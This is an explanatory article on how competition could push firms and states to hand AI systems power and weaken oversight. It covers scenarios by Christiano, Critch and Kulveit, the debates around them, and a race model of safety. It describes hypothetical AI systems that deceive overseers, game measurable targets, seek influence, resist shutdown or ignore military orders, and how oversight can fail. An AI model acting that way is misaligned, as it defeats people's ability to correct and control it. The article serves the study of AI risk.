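# Competitive pressure and the race to give AI systems real-world power: the argument, the cases and the counter-evidence

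## What the argument claims, step by step

Some researchers think that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) through ordinary competition. They argue that companies, investors and governments give AI systems more money, tools, machinery and weapons because their rivals do, and check the systems less over time. This could happen even if nobody intends harm and no system rebels. Jan Kulveit and co-authors call the result gradual disempowerment, meaning that humans gradually lose influence over economies, states and culture as AI replaces human participation.

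Suppose two wholesalers, Alder and Birch, sell the same goods to the same shops. At Alder, a clerk matches each supplier's invoice to an order and a manager approves the payment, which takes about a week. Birch gives this work to an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or making payments, rather than only answering questions. Birch's agent pays within the hour without anyone's approval. Suppliers like being paid early, so they offer Birch discounts and fill its orders first. Birch also needs only two people in accounts, while Alder needs eight.

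Birch has delegated, meaning that it lets an AI system make decisions a person used to make. It also had to grant the system access, which is whatever a system is technically able and permitted to act on, here a bank account, an email address and the order book. Birch gave up oversight, the ability of people to see what a system does, approve or stop it, and undo the result. It could have kept some oversight by letting the agent choose which invoices to pay while a person kept the bank password, or by requiring a manager's approval above a certain sum. If Birch later connects the agent to its warehouse forklifts, the agent will also have actuators, devices that turn a computer's output into physical movement. A mistake could then cause an injury, which can't be reversed with a refund.

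### Five steps and how to test them

Alder now has to decide whether to follow. The argument predicts that it will, and that the process does not stop there.

| Step | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Delegation brings an advantage | Whoever delegates more becomes faster, cheaper or stronger, even after paying for the errors | Errors, lawsuits or lost customers eat up the gain |
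| 2. Rivals copy it or lose ground | Rivals widen access soon after a competitor does, and give the competitor as their reason; those that refuse lose business or security | Cautious rivals hold or gain ground, or everyone adopts for reasons unrelated to the others |
| 3. Operators cut oversight because it is slow and costly | Approval steps disappear, or reviewers pass nearly everything, and the operator accepts this to save time or money | Operators keep or add checks under competition, by choice or because customers or regulators insist |
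| 4. Dependence makes reversal expensive | Operators keep a system after a serious failure because they lack the staff, skills or alternatives to do without it | An operator withdraws the system and recovers at modest cost |
| 5. People can no longer steer the result | Those in charge try to correct or stop the systems and fail, and no court, regulator or other authority can do it for them | People still redirect the systems, even if late or after an accident |

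There is good evidence that AI speeds up work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, cites a review of productivity studies that found typical gains of 20–60% under controlled conditions and 15–30% in most workplace experiments. Those figures measure the gain from using AI. The argument depends on a narrower gain, from letting the system act without a person's approval, and that gain must exceed the losses from the resulting mistakes.

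Delegating work to an AI system can look like a clear success in the first month and go wrong later, as it did at the payments company Klarna. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Klarna's AI assistant handled a reported 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, against a human average of eleven. Service on unusual cases then got much worse. The chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the firm committed to rehiring staff.

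It is hard to show that a firm adopted AI because its rivals did. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect competitors to outpace any firm that refuses to let AI guide its decisions, until it has little choice but to follow. But firms tend to buy a useful tool once it gets cheap, whether or not their rivals do, so a hundred firms that adopt the same agent in one year may each have decided independently. Evidence of copying has to come from timing, from stated reasons or, best of all, from a firm that held out and suffered for it. It also matters what rivals copy. In a race to the bottom, each party cuts safety because the others do, and all of them end up worse off. In a race to the top, safer practice wins customers, staff or permission to operate, so rivals copy it. For example, Birch's suppliers might insist on a human signature after a month of misdirected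 payments. Formal models of a safety race express this choice mathematically.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models oversight using two costs, the cost of automating a task (c_A) and the cost for a person to verify the result (c_H). More computing power and accumulated knowledge drive c_A down towards zero. But c_H rises, because people wait longer to learn whether the outcome of a long task was right, and because the experts who can judge it are scarce and expensive. As the gap widens, a firm can slow down for the check or skip it, and in the model economic pressure pushes it to skip. If Birch's agent made 10,000 payments a day and a proper check took two minutes, checking them all would occupy about 42 clerks for a full eight-hour day.

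Oversight can also fail even when every approval step is still in place. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents acting faster and on a larger scale than their overseers can follow, which can happen long before any visible failure. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a person in that position may keep "nominal authority" over a decision while losing any moral connection to the result.

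An approval button therefore proves very little about human control. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) offers better measures: the share of actions that AI tools initiate, the rate at which people override them, and whether a process becomes irreversible before anyone has properly reviewed it. A low override rate is ambiguous on its own, because people may be checking less or the agent may be making fewer mistakes. Checking whether people correct known errors helps to separate the two explanations. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

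None of that is yet evidence of competition, since reviewers at a monopoly get tired too. The argument applies only if an operator reduced the checks, or chose not to repair them, to save time or money that a rival was saving. Law can counter this pressure. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and a rule that binds every competitor in a market removes much of the reward for dropping the checks, provided somebody enforces it.

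Dependence builds up in people as well as in machinery. Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails. One clinical study found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) raises the same concern about AI companies. If they employ fewer researchers, they have less human labour for oversight, and the remaining researchers may lose the detailed knowledge of the code needed to find errors.

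Klarna is counter-evidence here because it changed course, but it did so while trained people were still available to hire. If every competitor had made the same cuts and nobody had trained replacements for ten years, changing course would have been much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues compare that situation to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. One firm's early reversal doesn't show whether a whole industry could change course years later.

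### What losing control means

Whether people have lost control of AI depends on the definition, and definitions vary. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar, covering any risk that arises because people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model (definition reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) compared the Code with the Safety Report's 2025 edition and found that only the report implied there was no clear way to regain control. They prefer to grade events by severity and persistence, from a "deviation" that people contain fairly easily up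 to human extinction.

Chin and colleagues begin with a prior question: what is control in the first place? They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, leaving out goals that would come about anyway (nobody controls the sunrise). It has four parts, each of which can fail:

- Birch must be able to set and change its goals. It loses that ability if it wants to stop paying a supplier and nobody left in the building knows how to alter the agent's instructions.
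- It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The loop breaks if no one reads the payment log, or if no one can recall a payment.
- It needs enough capacity for whatever turns up, which the authors call requisite variety. Two clerks cannot sort out a thousand disputed invoices in an afternoon.
- Its parts must pull in the same direction as the whole. An agent with instructions to pay as fast as possible may pay the same invoice twice.

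On this definition, people lose control when they can no longer get what they set out to get, even if no AI gains control. Control also depends on who holds it and at what level. A delivery company can lose control of one truck and still deliver the goods with another. Birch may be unable to follow its own payments while its bank can still freeze the account and a court can still order repayment. Chin and colleagues describe humanity's loss of control as a gradual accumulation of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever made them.

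This definition is so broad that, as they accept, loss of control has existed for a long time and requires nothing close to superintelligence. The competitive argument needs a stricter end point, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down AI systems whose actions matter to them. If the bank can still freeze the account, Birch is in trouble but the fifth step has not happened.

### Rogue systems and deliberate misuse

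Discussion of AI loss of control typically concerns a different route, in which one capable, misaligned system takes over. Such a system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, and hides what it does or resists shutdown. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control, and uses passive loss of control for cases where wide reliance on AI for decisions undermines human control. Misuse is a separate problem, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly distinguish between losing control structurally, through dependence; intentionally, when somebody releases a dangerous system; and accidentally, when automated AI research outpaces its safeguards.

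In the scenario that 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes, AI systems follow human directions, and the trouble comes from what competition gives people reason to tell them to do. This problem needs a different remedy from the problem of AI systems that disobey. A perfectly obedient payment agent would leave Alder under the same pressure, perhaps more, since an obedient agent is a better product.

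In practice, each route depends on how much access the system has. The Safety Report names three conditions for active loss of control: a system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Competition mainly affects the third. The report warns that deployers may come under pressure to spend less on safeguards, such as limits on access and permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop. A misaligned agent that can only read Birch's invoices can write a false summary of them, but one with authority over the bank account can empty it, as can a thief who hijacks the agent.

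Stix and colleagues call the general form of this a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger may be a malfunction rather than misalignment, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. When an agent wipes a company's files, the damage is evidence about the agent and its safeguards. To learn whether competition contributed, we have to look at how the agent got permission to delete the files.

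### What firms, investors and states lose by waiting

A firm that waits risks losing customers and profit margin, but it can often win them back. Alder, for example, can buy the same agent next year, probably cheaper and with fewer faults. Waiting becomes dangerous only if early adopters gain a lasting lead through data, contracts or scale. The Safety Report lists the expectation of such a lead among the forces that shape deployment, and even a mistaken expectation is enough to persuade a board to adopt early.

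Investors lose returns relative to other investors. They do not run the systems, so weak oversight hurts them late, when the share price falls, while a competitor's higher margin appears in the next quarter's results. They can influence safety indirectly by moving their money from Alder to Birch, or threatening to. Their influence can also favor stronger oversight if they come to expect that accidents will be expensive.

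For states, security is at stake, and a state that falls behind may not get a second chance. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that, with no central authority above them, states guard their relative power out of necessity. They fear that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival. For comparison, they cite the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set, before the first atomic test, on the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Chin and colleagues are more sceptical of the premise. The thought that "the other side might be doing it" can drive a state to hand over military decisions to AI even when the threat is only perceived, and sellers of the technology may have exaggerated it. A defence ministry often has to guess what its rivals are doing, whereas a firm can at least look up a competitor's prices.

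### Observation and forecast

People can observe advantage, copying and cuts to oversight today, given a firm's accounts, its logs and some honest interviews. They can observe dependence only in part, because researchers can measure lost skills and watch individual firms try to reverse it but cannot yet estimate what it would cost to withdraw AI from a whole economy. The claim that people will end up unable to steer is a forecast.

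Existing assessments of loss of control do little to test this argument. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade of its quality, not a probability. They covered systems available up to mid-2025 and deliberately left out the passive, delegated route. The Safety Report, based on evidence published before December 2025, concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for active loss of control. That finding also doesn't establish how far firms and governments could still take back what they have delegated. Stix and colleagues think, on theoretical grounds, that society will probably reach a state of vulnerability if nobody manages the pressures towards it.

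The main opposing view is that there will be time to adjust. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI's economic and social effects will arrive over decades, and that control will stay mainly with people and organisations, whose work will increasingly consist of controlling AI. 80,000 Hours takes the danger seriously but accepts that advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or that systems that are not scheming might cause trouble well short of catastrophe. Much of this disagreement is about pace. Over thirty years, an industry can make Klarna's mistake, notice it and rehire. The pessimistic case requires dependence on AI to become hard to reverse before firms can make such corrections. The early stages of that dependence are hard to distinguish from success, because the first firms to delegate benefit from doing so.

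## Three written scenarios and the objections to them

Nobody has yet observed all five steps in one place, so the case that they would end in a general loss of control rests on written scenarios. Three come up often in the debate: one by Paul Christiano (2019), one by Andrew Critch (2021), and a paper by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors (2025). In all three, people grow richer for a time while losing control of events. The scenarios differ on whether the AI systems themselves are at fault, and the remedy depends on that.

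### Targets that drift from what people want

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Christiano, disputes the common picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious AI takes its makers by surprise. Its first part distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote has no such clear measure of success. Likewise, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase wealth on paper than real control over resources. Institutions already favour what they can count. Machine learning gives easily measured goals a further advantage, because it improves a system by trial and error against a score and can try far more strategies than people can.

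Suppose Birch, the wholesaler with the automated payments, judges its agent by the number of complaints from suppliers. The agent could bring complaints close to zero by paying every invoice immediately, including the false ones. Birch would notice the losses and add a second target, such as a limit on fraud. Christiano expects fixes like this to work for a while. In his scenario, the systems eventually become too complex for people to devise the fixes themselves, so they give that job to AI too, which again works towards something easy to measure.

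In this scenario, managers, investors, police chiefs and legislators set the targets and let AI choose the means. Companies raise their profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors own more and more, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money has made a difference. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures. Nobody stops this, partly because people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Informed observers disagree in good faith, since people really are getting richer. Some states do slow down, but they "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily".

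The first part contains little about rivalry beyond that remark about states. Its argument depends mainly on the fifth step, people's inability to steer, which Christiano reaches without anyone removing an approval step. The overseers remain in place, but they see only measurements that the systems have learned to improve. The post offers no data. People are known to game a measure once rewards depend on it, but Christiano is forecasting that AI systems would do so faster than anyone could repair the measures. His forecast is conditional on developers failing at "intent alignment", meaning that they fail to build systems that try to do what their users want.

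The second part of *What failure looks like* concerns systems that seek influence for its own sake, which is mostly the rogue-AI route. It includes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. Christiano also argues that because precautions are expensive, societies may wait for a clear warning before taking them, but if they are good at catching small failures early, a medium-sized warning may never come. This makes the forecast hard to test against accident records, because we would see a run of minor, well-handled accidents if oversight were working, and might also see one while the danger grew.

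### A web of automated companies

Competition is central to Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that many powerful parties are involved and none is the main cause of the disaster.

The story starts with software that reads a company's cash flows and messages and recommends better decisions. Managers soon let it direct their staff. Companies that hold back fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies trade fastest with each other, and those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions. Within a few years software and robots have replaced almost all the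 staff, who leave with generous payouts.

Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to bring a legal case, because antitrust law is based mainly on harm to consumers. Board members can't tell whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web for their basic needs and it is too well defended to stop. It then uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

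Critch then retells the story with the parts changed. In one version, engineers automate their work before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and regulators demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries either follow or lose importance. Both versions end the same way as the original. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out each part. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the stray catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. To keep one friend away from the restaurant, it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going. By the same reasoning, aligning or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the web.

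A shorter story in the same post applies this to weapons. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, people monitor the output and have public instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack. One false alarm leads to the same outcome in both versions, because the policy of answering threats with threats has already determined what the people in the loop will do.

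In the production web, boards give up management, companies give up engineering, and states give up their rules, each because a rival would profit if it refused. The argument depends most on the second step, copying. The fourth, dependence, explains why people recognise the danger too late to act on it. Critch presents the matching endings as a sign that the process is robust, but one author wrote all of them, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. One reader who admired the post objected that in these stories a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers sometimes revolt. Critch himself cites policy research which found that races to the top have also happened, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries. The production web is therefore a reason to examine each industry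 separately.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors released *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025. A version appeared at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper (one that argues for a view), titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that governments and economies serve people because these institutions have always needed people to do the work. Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the argument's six claims one by one in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) and largely endorses them.

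| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Economies, governments and similar systems broadly produce what people want, but not automatically | Observation, though people dispute how well they do it |
| People keep them that way openly, by voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought | Voting and buying are observable; the implicit part is an inference, since nobody has seen a society without it |
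| If the systems need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and results may drift from what people want | Argument, with a partial comparison to states that live on oil |
| Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively | The harmful rewards are observable; the effect of AI is a forecast |
| Trouble in one system makes others worse, as when companies use their wealth to shape the law | Observation of lobbying, extended to AI by argument |
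| If the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to survive | Forecast |

The paper lists four incentives to adopt AI in the economy. The first, competitive pressure, is the one that troubles Alder. The second is scalability. Training an accountant takes years, while a company can copy a working agent as fast as it can pay for computing power. The third is governance gaps, which make people comparatively expensive because employers owe them a minimum wage, safe conditions and social contributions, while few such rules or taxes apply to AI. The fourth, anticipatory disinvestment, can start before AI can do the job well. If students, schools and employers expect a profession to disappear, they stop investing in its skills, and people become worse at it than they would have been.

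Only competitive pressure requires a rival. A monopolist would also respond to the other three, so a company that automates to save payroll tax is not evidence for the second step. Disinvestment is more relevant to the fourth step, because it reduces the number of trained people a company like Klarna could rehire.

The most distinctive argument is that a government living mainly on taxes from AI profits has little reason to give its citizens a say. If AI also does the work of officials, police and soldiers, citizens can no longer block a policy by refusing to carry it out. The closest evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or minerals and depend less on taxing their people. Many are autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when the state needs taxpayers less. Mowshowitz gives little weight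 to taxes and more to the power to strike or rebel. He notes that even dictators have had to keep people alive and able to work and fight.

Culture changes in a similar way. AI systems produce more of the art, provide some of the companionship, and give states new ways to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for people to organise. Employers, officials and audiences all hand some human roles to AI, and problems in one area obstruct repairs in another. For example, voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from AI will spend some of that profit on changing voters' minds and the law.

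In this scenario, the fourth step is that people come to depend on AI, as in the other two, and that institutions also stop depending on people. The authors think this second change is what finally removes human influence. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

### Competition as natural selection

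Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition shapes AI systems as natural selection shapes living things. Selection needs variation, traits that pass from one generation to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI development has all three, since companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones, and drop those that do badly. Birch's way of working becomes more common as Alder shrinks, even if Alder's managers never copy it. Hendrycks expects the process to favour systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power.

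Which AI traits spread, though, depends on what buyers and regulators reward. People turned wolves into dogs by selecting for traits they liked. If unreliable AI loses in the market, selection favours reliability. Driverless cars are a test of this claim. But Christiano's scenario suggests that buyers reward the reliability they can measure.

The speed of selection also matters. Critch feared that companies with no aim except to acquire more resources would displace those that also care about people. Christiano estimated in reply that if the average party reinvests 99% of its income and a more humane one reinvests 95%, the humane party's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the share is multiplied by 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69, so it falls by a little under a third.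 On those numbers, caring about people costs little, but the calculation covers only the money spent on them. It leaves out what a company loses by making decisions more slowly, which is the loss that worries Alder, and it assumes that nobody uses a temporary lead to take the other's property.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and his co-authors, describes this process as an erosion of control. The emphasis has shifted from selection to dependence, which the paper illustrates with a comparison to a power grid. The passage extrapolates from current incentives and does not measure how far control has eroded.

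### Would loyal AI systems warn their owners?

Christiano raised the main objection to Critch's story in the comments on the post. He asked why the shareholders end up with nothing. He argued that a company whose AI systems really served its shareholders would automate just as thoroughly and trade just as fast, but would still pay out the proceeds when they asked. Its automated chief executive would tell the board where things were heading, and if oxygen were running short, its systems would work on securing oxygen for their owners. Since none of this happens in the production web, he concluded that its AI systems must be misaligned in the ordinary sense, and that the remedy is to align them.

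Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. The number 0.9999 is close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. This assumes that small errors compound and that nobody corrects them. He then described how a board might stop supervising an automated chief executive. At first the chief executive meets the directors regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to go ahead without consulting them. It warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well, and they tell it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, and Critch noted that antitrust law is an obstacle to one.

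To Christiano, a system is clearly misaligned if it keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting from what they really want. The two were partly arguing about a word, but they also raised a practical question about how much effort it takes to check a system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a board that skips the check has cut oversight to keep up with its rivals, which is exactly the third step. If each check takes a large part of the effort that went into building the system, the boards need a technical method that makes checking easier, and a treaty between them would not supply one.

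Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that if AI advisers didn't lie to the leaders of the major powers about a coming extermination, those leaders would learn that they too were about to die. The major powers are few enough to bargain with one another and strong enough to force everyone else to slow down. He compared the situation to avoiding nuclear war, where leaders have protected themselves, and contrasted it with climate policy, where they would mostly be protecting others. He accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with good advice, but thought it unlikely. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures will end in human extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI power. These figures are personal judgements, not based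 on a model or data set.

The same dispute arose over *Gradual Disempowerment* in 2025. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that if AI systems served their users well at little extra cost, people would ask them what an arrangement would lead to, and an answer such as "you will lose all your power" would deter them. He argued that directors, shareholders and politicians would respond this way out of self-interest, because they want to keep their own power.

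One of the paper's authors conceded that solving alignment might be enough, and that the paper had not directly addressed this objection. This author thinks the open question is how hard it is for rivals to agree to hold back. If it is easy, things may go well, but if it is hard, people may walk into the trap knowingly. Another reply was that AI systems mostly serve institutions, not individuals. A chief executive or prime minister often carries out what the organisation demands, and an AI system loyal to the organisation strengthens those demands. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, pointed out that good advice must reach nearly everyone who matters. If half of the decision-makers let their AI assistants negotiate a treaty against cutting oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues.

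A defender of the paper reduced the disagreement to two teams. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same, on condition that its people stay in charge. If only the stronger team survives, A wins, and its people are no longer in power. Greenblatt answered that the condition puts B at almost no disadvantage once AI systems are trustworthy, because B's system can compete just as hard and still follow orders about how to use what it wins. The main disadvantage comes from the work of making the system trustworthy. Suppose B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, and spends one month on safety work that succeeds half the time. B then stays ahead in a third of cases and has a trustworthy system in half of those, so its chance of success falls from one half to one sixth.

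That is a large loss for a month of caution, but B suffers it only once. Greenblatt took this to be the main point of disagreement. He expects making AI safe to be a one-time burden, after which loyal systems compete on equal terms, while his opponent expects a new temptation to skip the checks with each generation. Both sides rely on analogies. Optimists point to decades without nuclear war, and pessimists to slow progress on climate change despite clear scientific advice. Researchers could now study how boards respond when their own AI warns them against a profitable course, and we would learn more from that than from either analogy.

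### Ownership, votes and the chance to reverse

Another objection is that people will remain the legal owners of AI and will keep their votes. The economist Tyler Cowen, whose response Mowshowitz quotes and answers, asks when humans were ever in control. He notes that cheap copies of AI models are already spreading ownership, sees no reason why AI systems from rival countries would join forces against people, and expects "checks and balances forever".

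Mowshowitz replies that the paper describes AI systems pushing people out by competing with one another, and never assumes that the systems join forces. He adds that checks and balances among humans have not given monkeys what they want. More boldly, he predicts that many owners will set their AI systems free to act alone, because tight control is slow, and that owners who refuse will lose. Today's evidence is closer to Cowen's view, since few shareholders know what their companies are doing, yet they receive dividends and willingly buy more shares. Another critic of the paper emphasized this point and suggested that the likelier danger is a small group of people holding all the power. One of the paper's authors answered that AI systems could gain decision-making power in practice without any legal rights, and that a chief executive who notices a harmful practice can end it in one company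 but not in competitors that share it.

An example from this debate shows why most workers would have little leverage either way. One company employs a person for $5,000 a month and runs five AI workers that cost another $5,000. Its competitor spends $10,000 on ten AI workers. If each AI worker does as much as the person, the competitor gets the output of ten workers while the first company gets the output of six for the same money, and investors prefer the competitor. Greenblatt did not dispute that people might lose their jobs, but he claimed that some humans would stay in control and could easily afford to keep everyone else alive, since feeding all of humanity costs around 1% of world output today. His opponent replied that living as comfortably as people do now costs far more than food.

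If a handful of owners still direct the AI systems, humanity as a whole has not lost control in the sense of the fifth step. Most people would still have lost it, because they could no longer correct the systems that decide how they live. Someone who fears concentrated power and someone who fears disempowerment can therefore expect much the same future for the average citizen. They would choose different safeguards, because an AI system that perfectly obeys its owner helps prevent the loss of all human control but does not protect people who own no AI from those who do.

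Votes protect people only if they are used while governments can still enforce the result. States have undone dangerous dependence before. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators and aerosols relied on them. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European Union countries replaced most of their Russian pipeline gas within about two years, at great expense. These cases count against any claim that competition makes reversal impossible, but in both of them governments and companies could buy a substitute. For an economy that runs on AI, the substitute would largely be trained people, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right about disinvestment, there would be fewer of them each year that governments waited.

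## A mathematical model of a safety race, and experiments with competing AI models

In Greenblatt's example, team B spent a fixed month on safety work. Real teams can choose how careful to be, and each team's best choice depends on what the others do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the consequences in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short paper for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several later models of AI races build on theirs.

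### How a lead pays for safety

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the other teams took.

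A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by D. Once the leader has chosen its safety level s, the second team has two options:

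- It can let the leader win, which is worth s × (1 − e) to it.
- It can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D. That is worth almost s − D, its chance of success.

Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that won't get it overtaken, because anything lower adds risk without any benefit. That level is D/e, but safety can't exceed 1, so the leader's safety is the smaller of 1 and D/e, which is the formula in the paper.

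With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain full safety and there is no disaster.

The first of these cases shows how the race to the bottom works even when both teams understand the danger and neither makes a mistake. If the leader starts at full safety, the second team can win with safety just under 0.8, and it prefers that to the 0.5 it would get from losing. The leader then lowers its own safety to get back in front, the second team responds in the same way, and they continue until the leader is at 0.4 and the second team is at 0.2, where the second team gains nothing by overtaking. The race is now worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the second team, whereas full safety on both sides would have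 been worth 1 and 0.5.

D measures these leads on the same scale as safety, not in months, so a rival could cancel a lead of 0.2 by giving up a fifth of full safety. Nobody knows how to convert the gap between two real developers into that unit, so we can use the formula to work out which way the risk moves, but not to calculate an actual probability.

### More teams, and more knowledge about them

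In the paper, capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners. Armstrong and his co-authors compare three situations, in which teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
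| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When everyone's capability is known, extra teams add danger because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. That gap averages 0.67 here with two teams and 0.33 with five. When teams know only their own capability, extra teams slightly reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team seldom wins against a large field. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

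Armstrong and colleagues were surprised by how knowledge of capabilities affects safety. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. At maximum enmity, teams that know only their own capability are safer than teams that know everyone's, because a team that discovers a rival just behind it has a strong reason to cut corners. When enmity and μ are both low, though, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them and, in some situations, keeping capabilities secret, although they admit that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

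That advice is awkward for anyone who wants AI developers to publish what their systems can do. It depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its decisiveness parameter, m, measures how reliably the better performer wins. If one state scores 0.2 more than the other, it wins about 55% of the time when m = 1 and 77% when m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety returns to the smaller of 1 and D/e.

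Risk is generally higher in more decisive races, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more. When luck matters more, states are better off knowing each other's capabilities, since many discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. Secrecy is safer only in bitter races with a predictable winner. In one plotted case, with enmity at 0.9, m must be above about 6 for secrecy to be safer.

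The paper also offers four historical examples. The United States was close behind when the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in 1957, and it then rushed its own satellite programme. The Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the true number secret, and the United States believed that it was far behind. By 1961 the United States had built 40 missiles against the Soviet Union's 4. These examples fit the theory but do not test it, because the authors chose them to illustrate it.

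More recent work also favours openness. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that choose how fast to advance when either could cause a disaster for both. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace. Without seeing its rival's capabilities, a firm can't tell whether the rival is holding back too.

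### One winner, costly safety and shared harm

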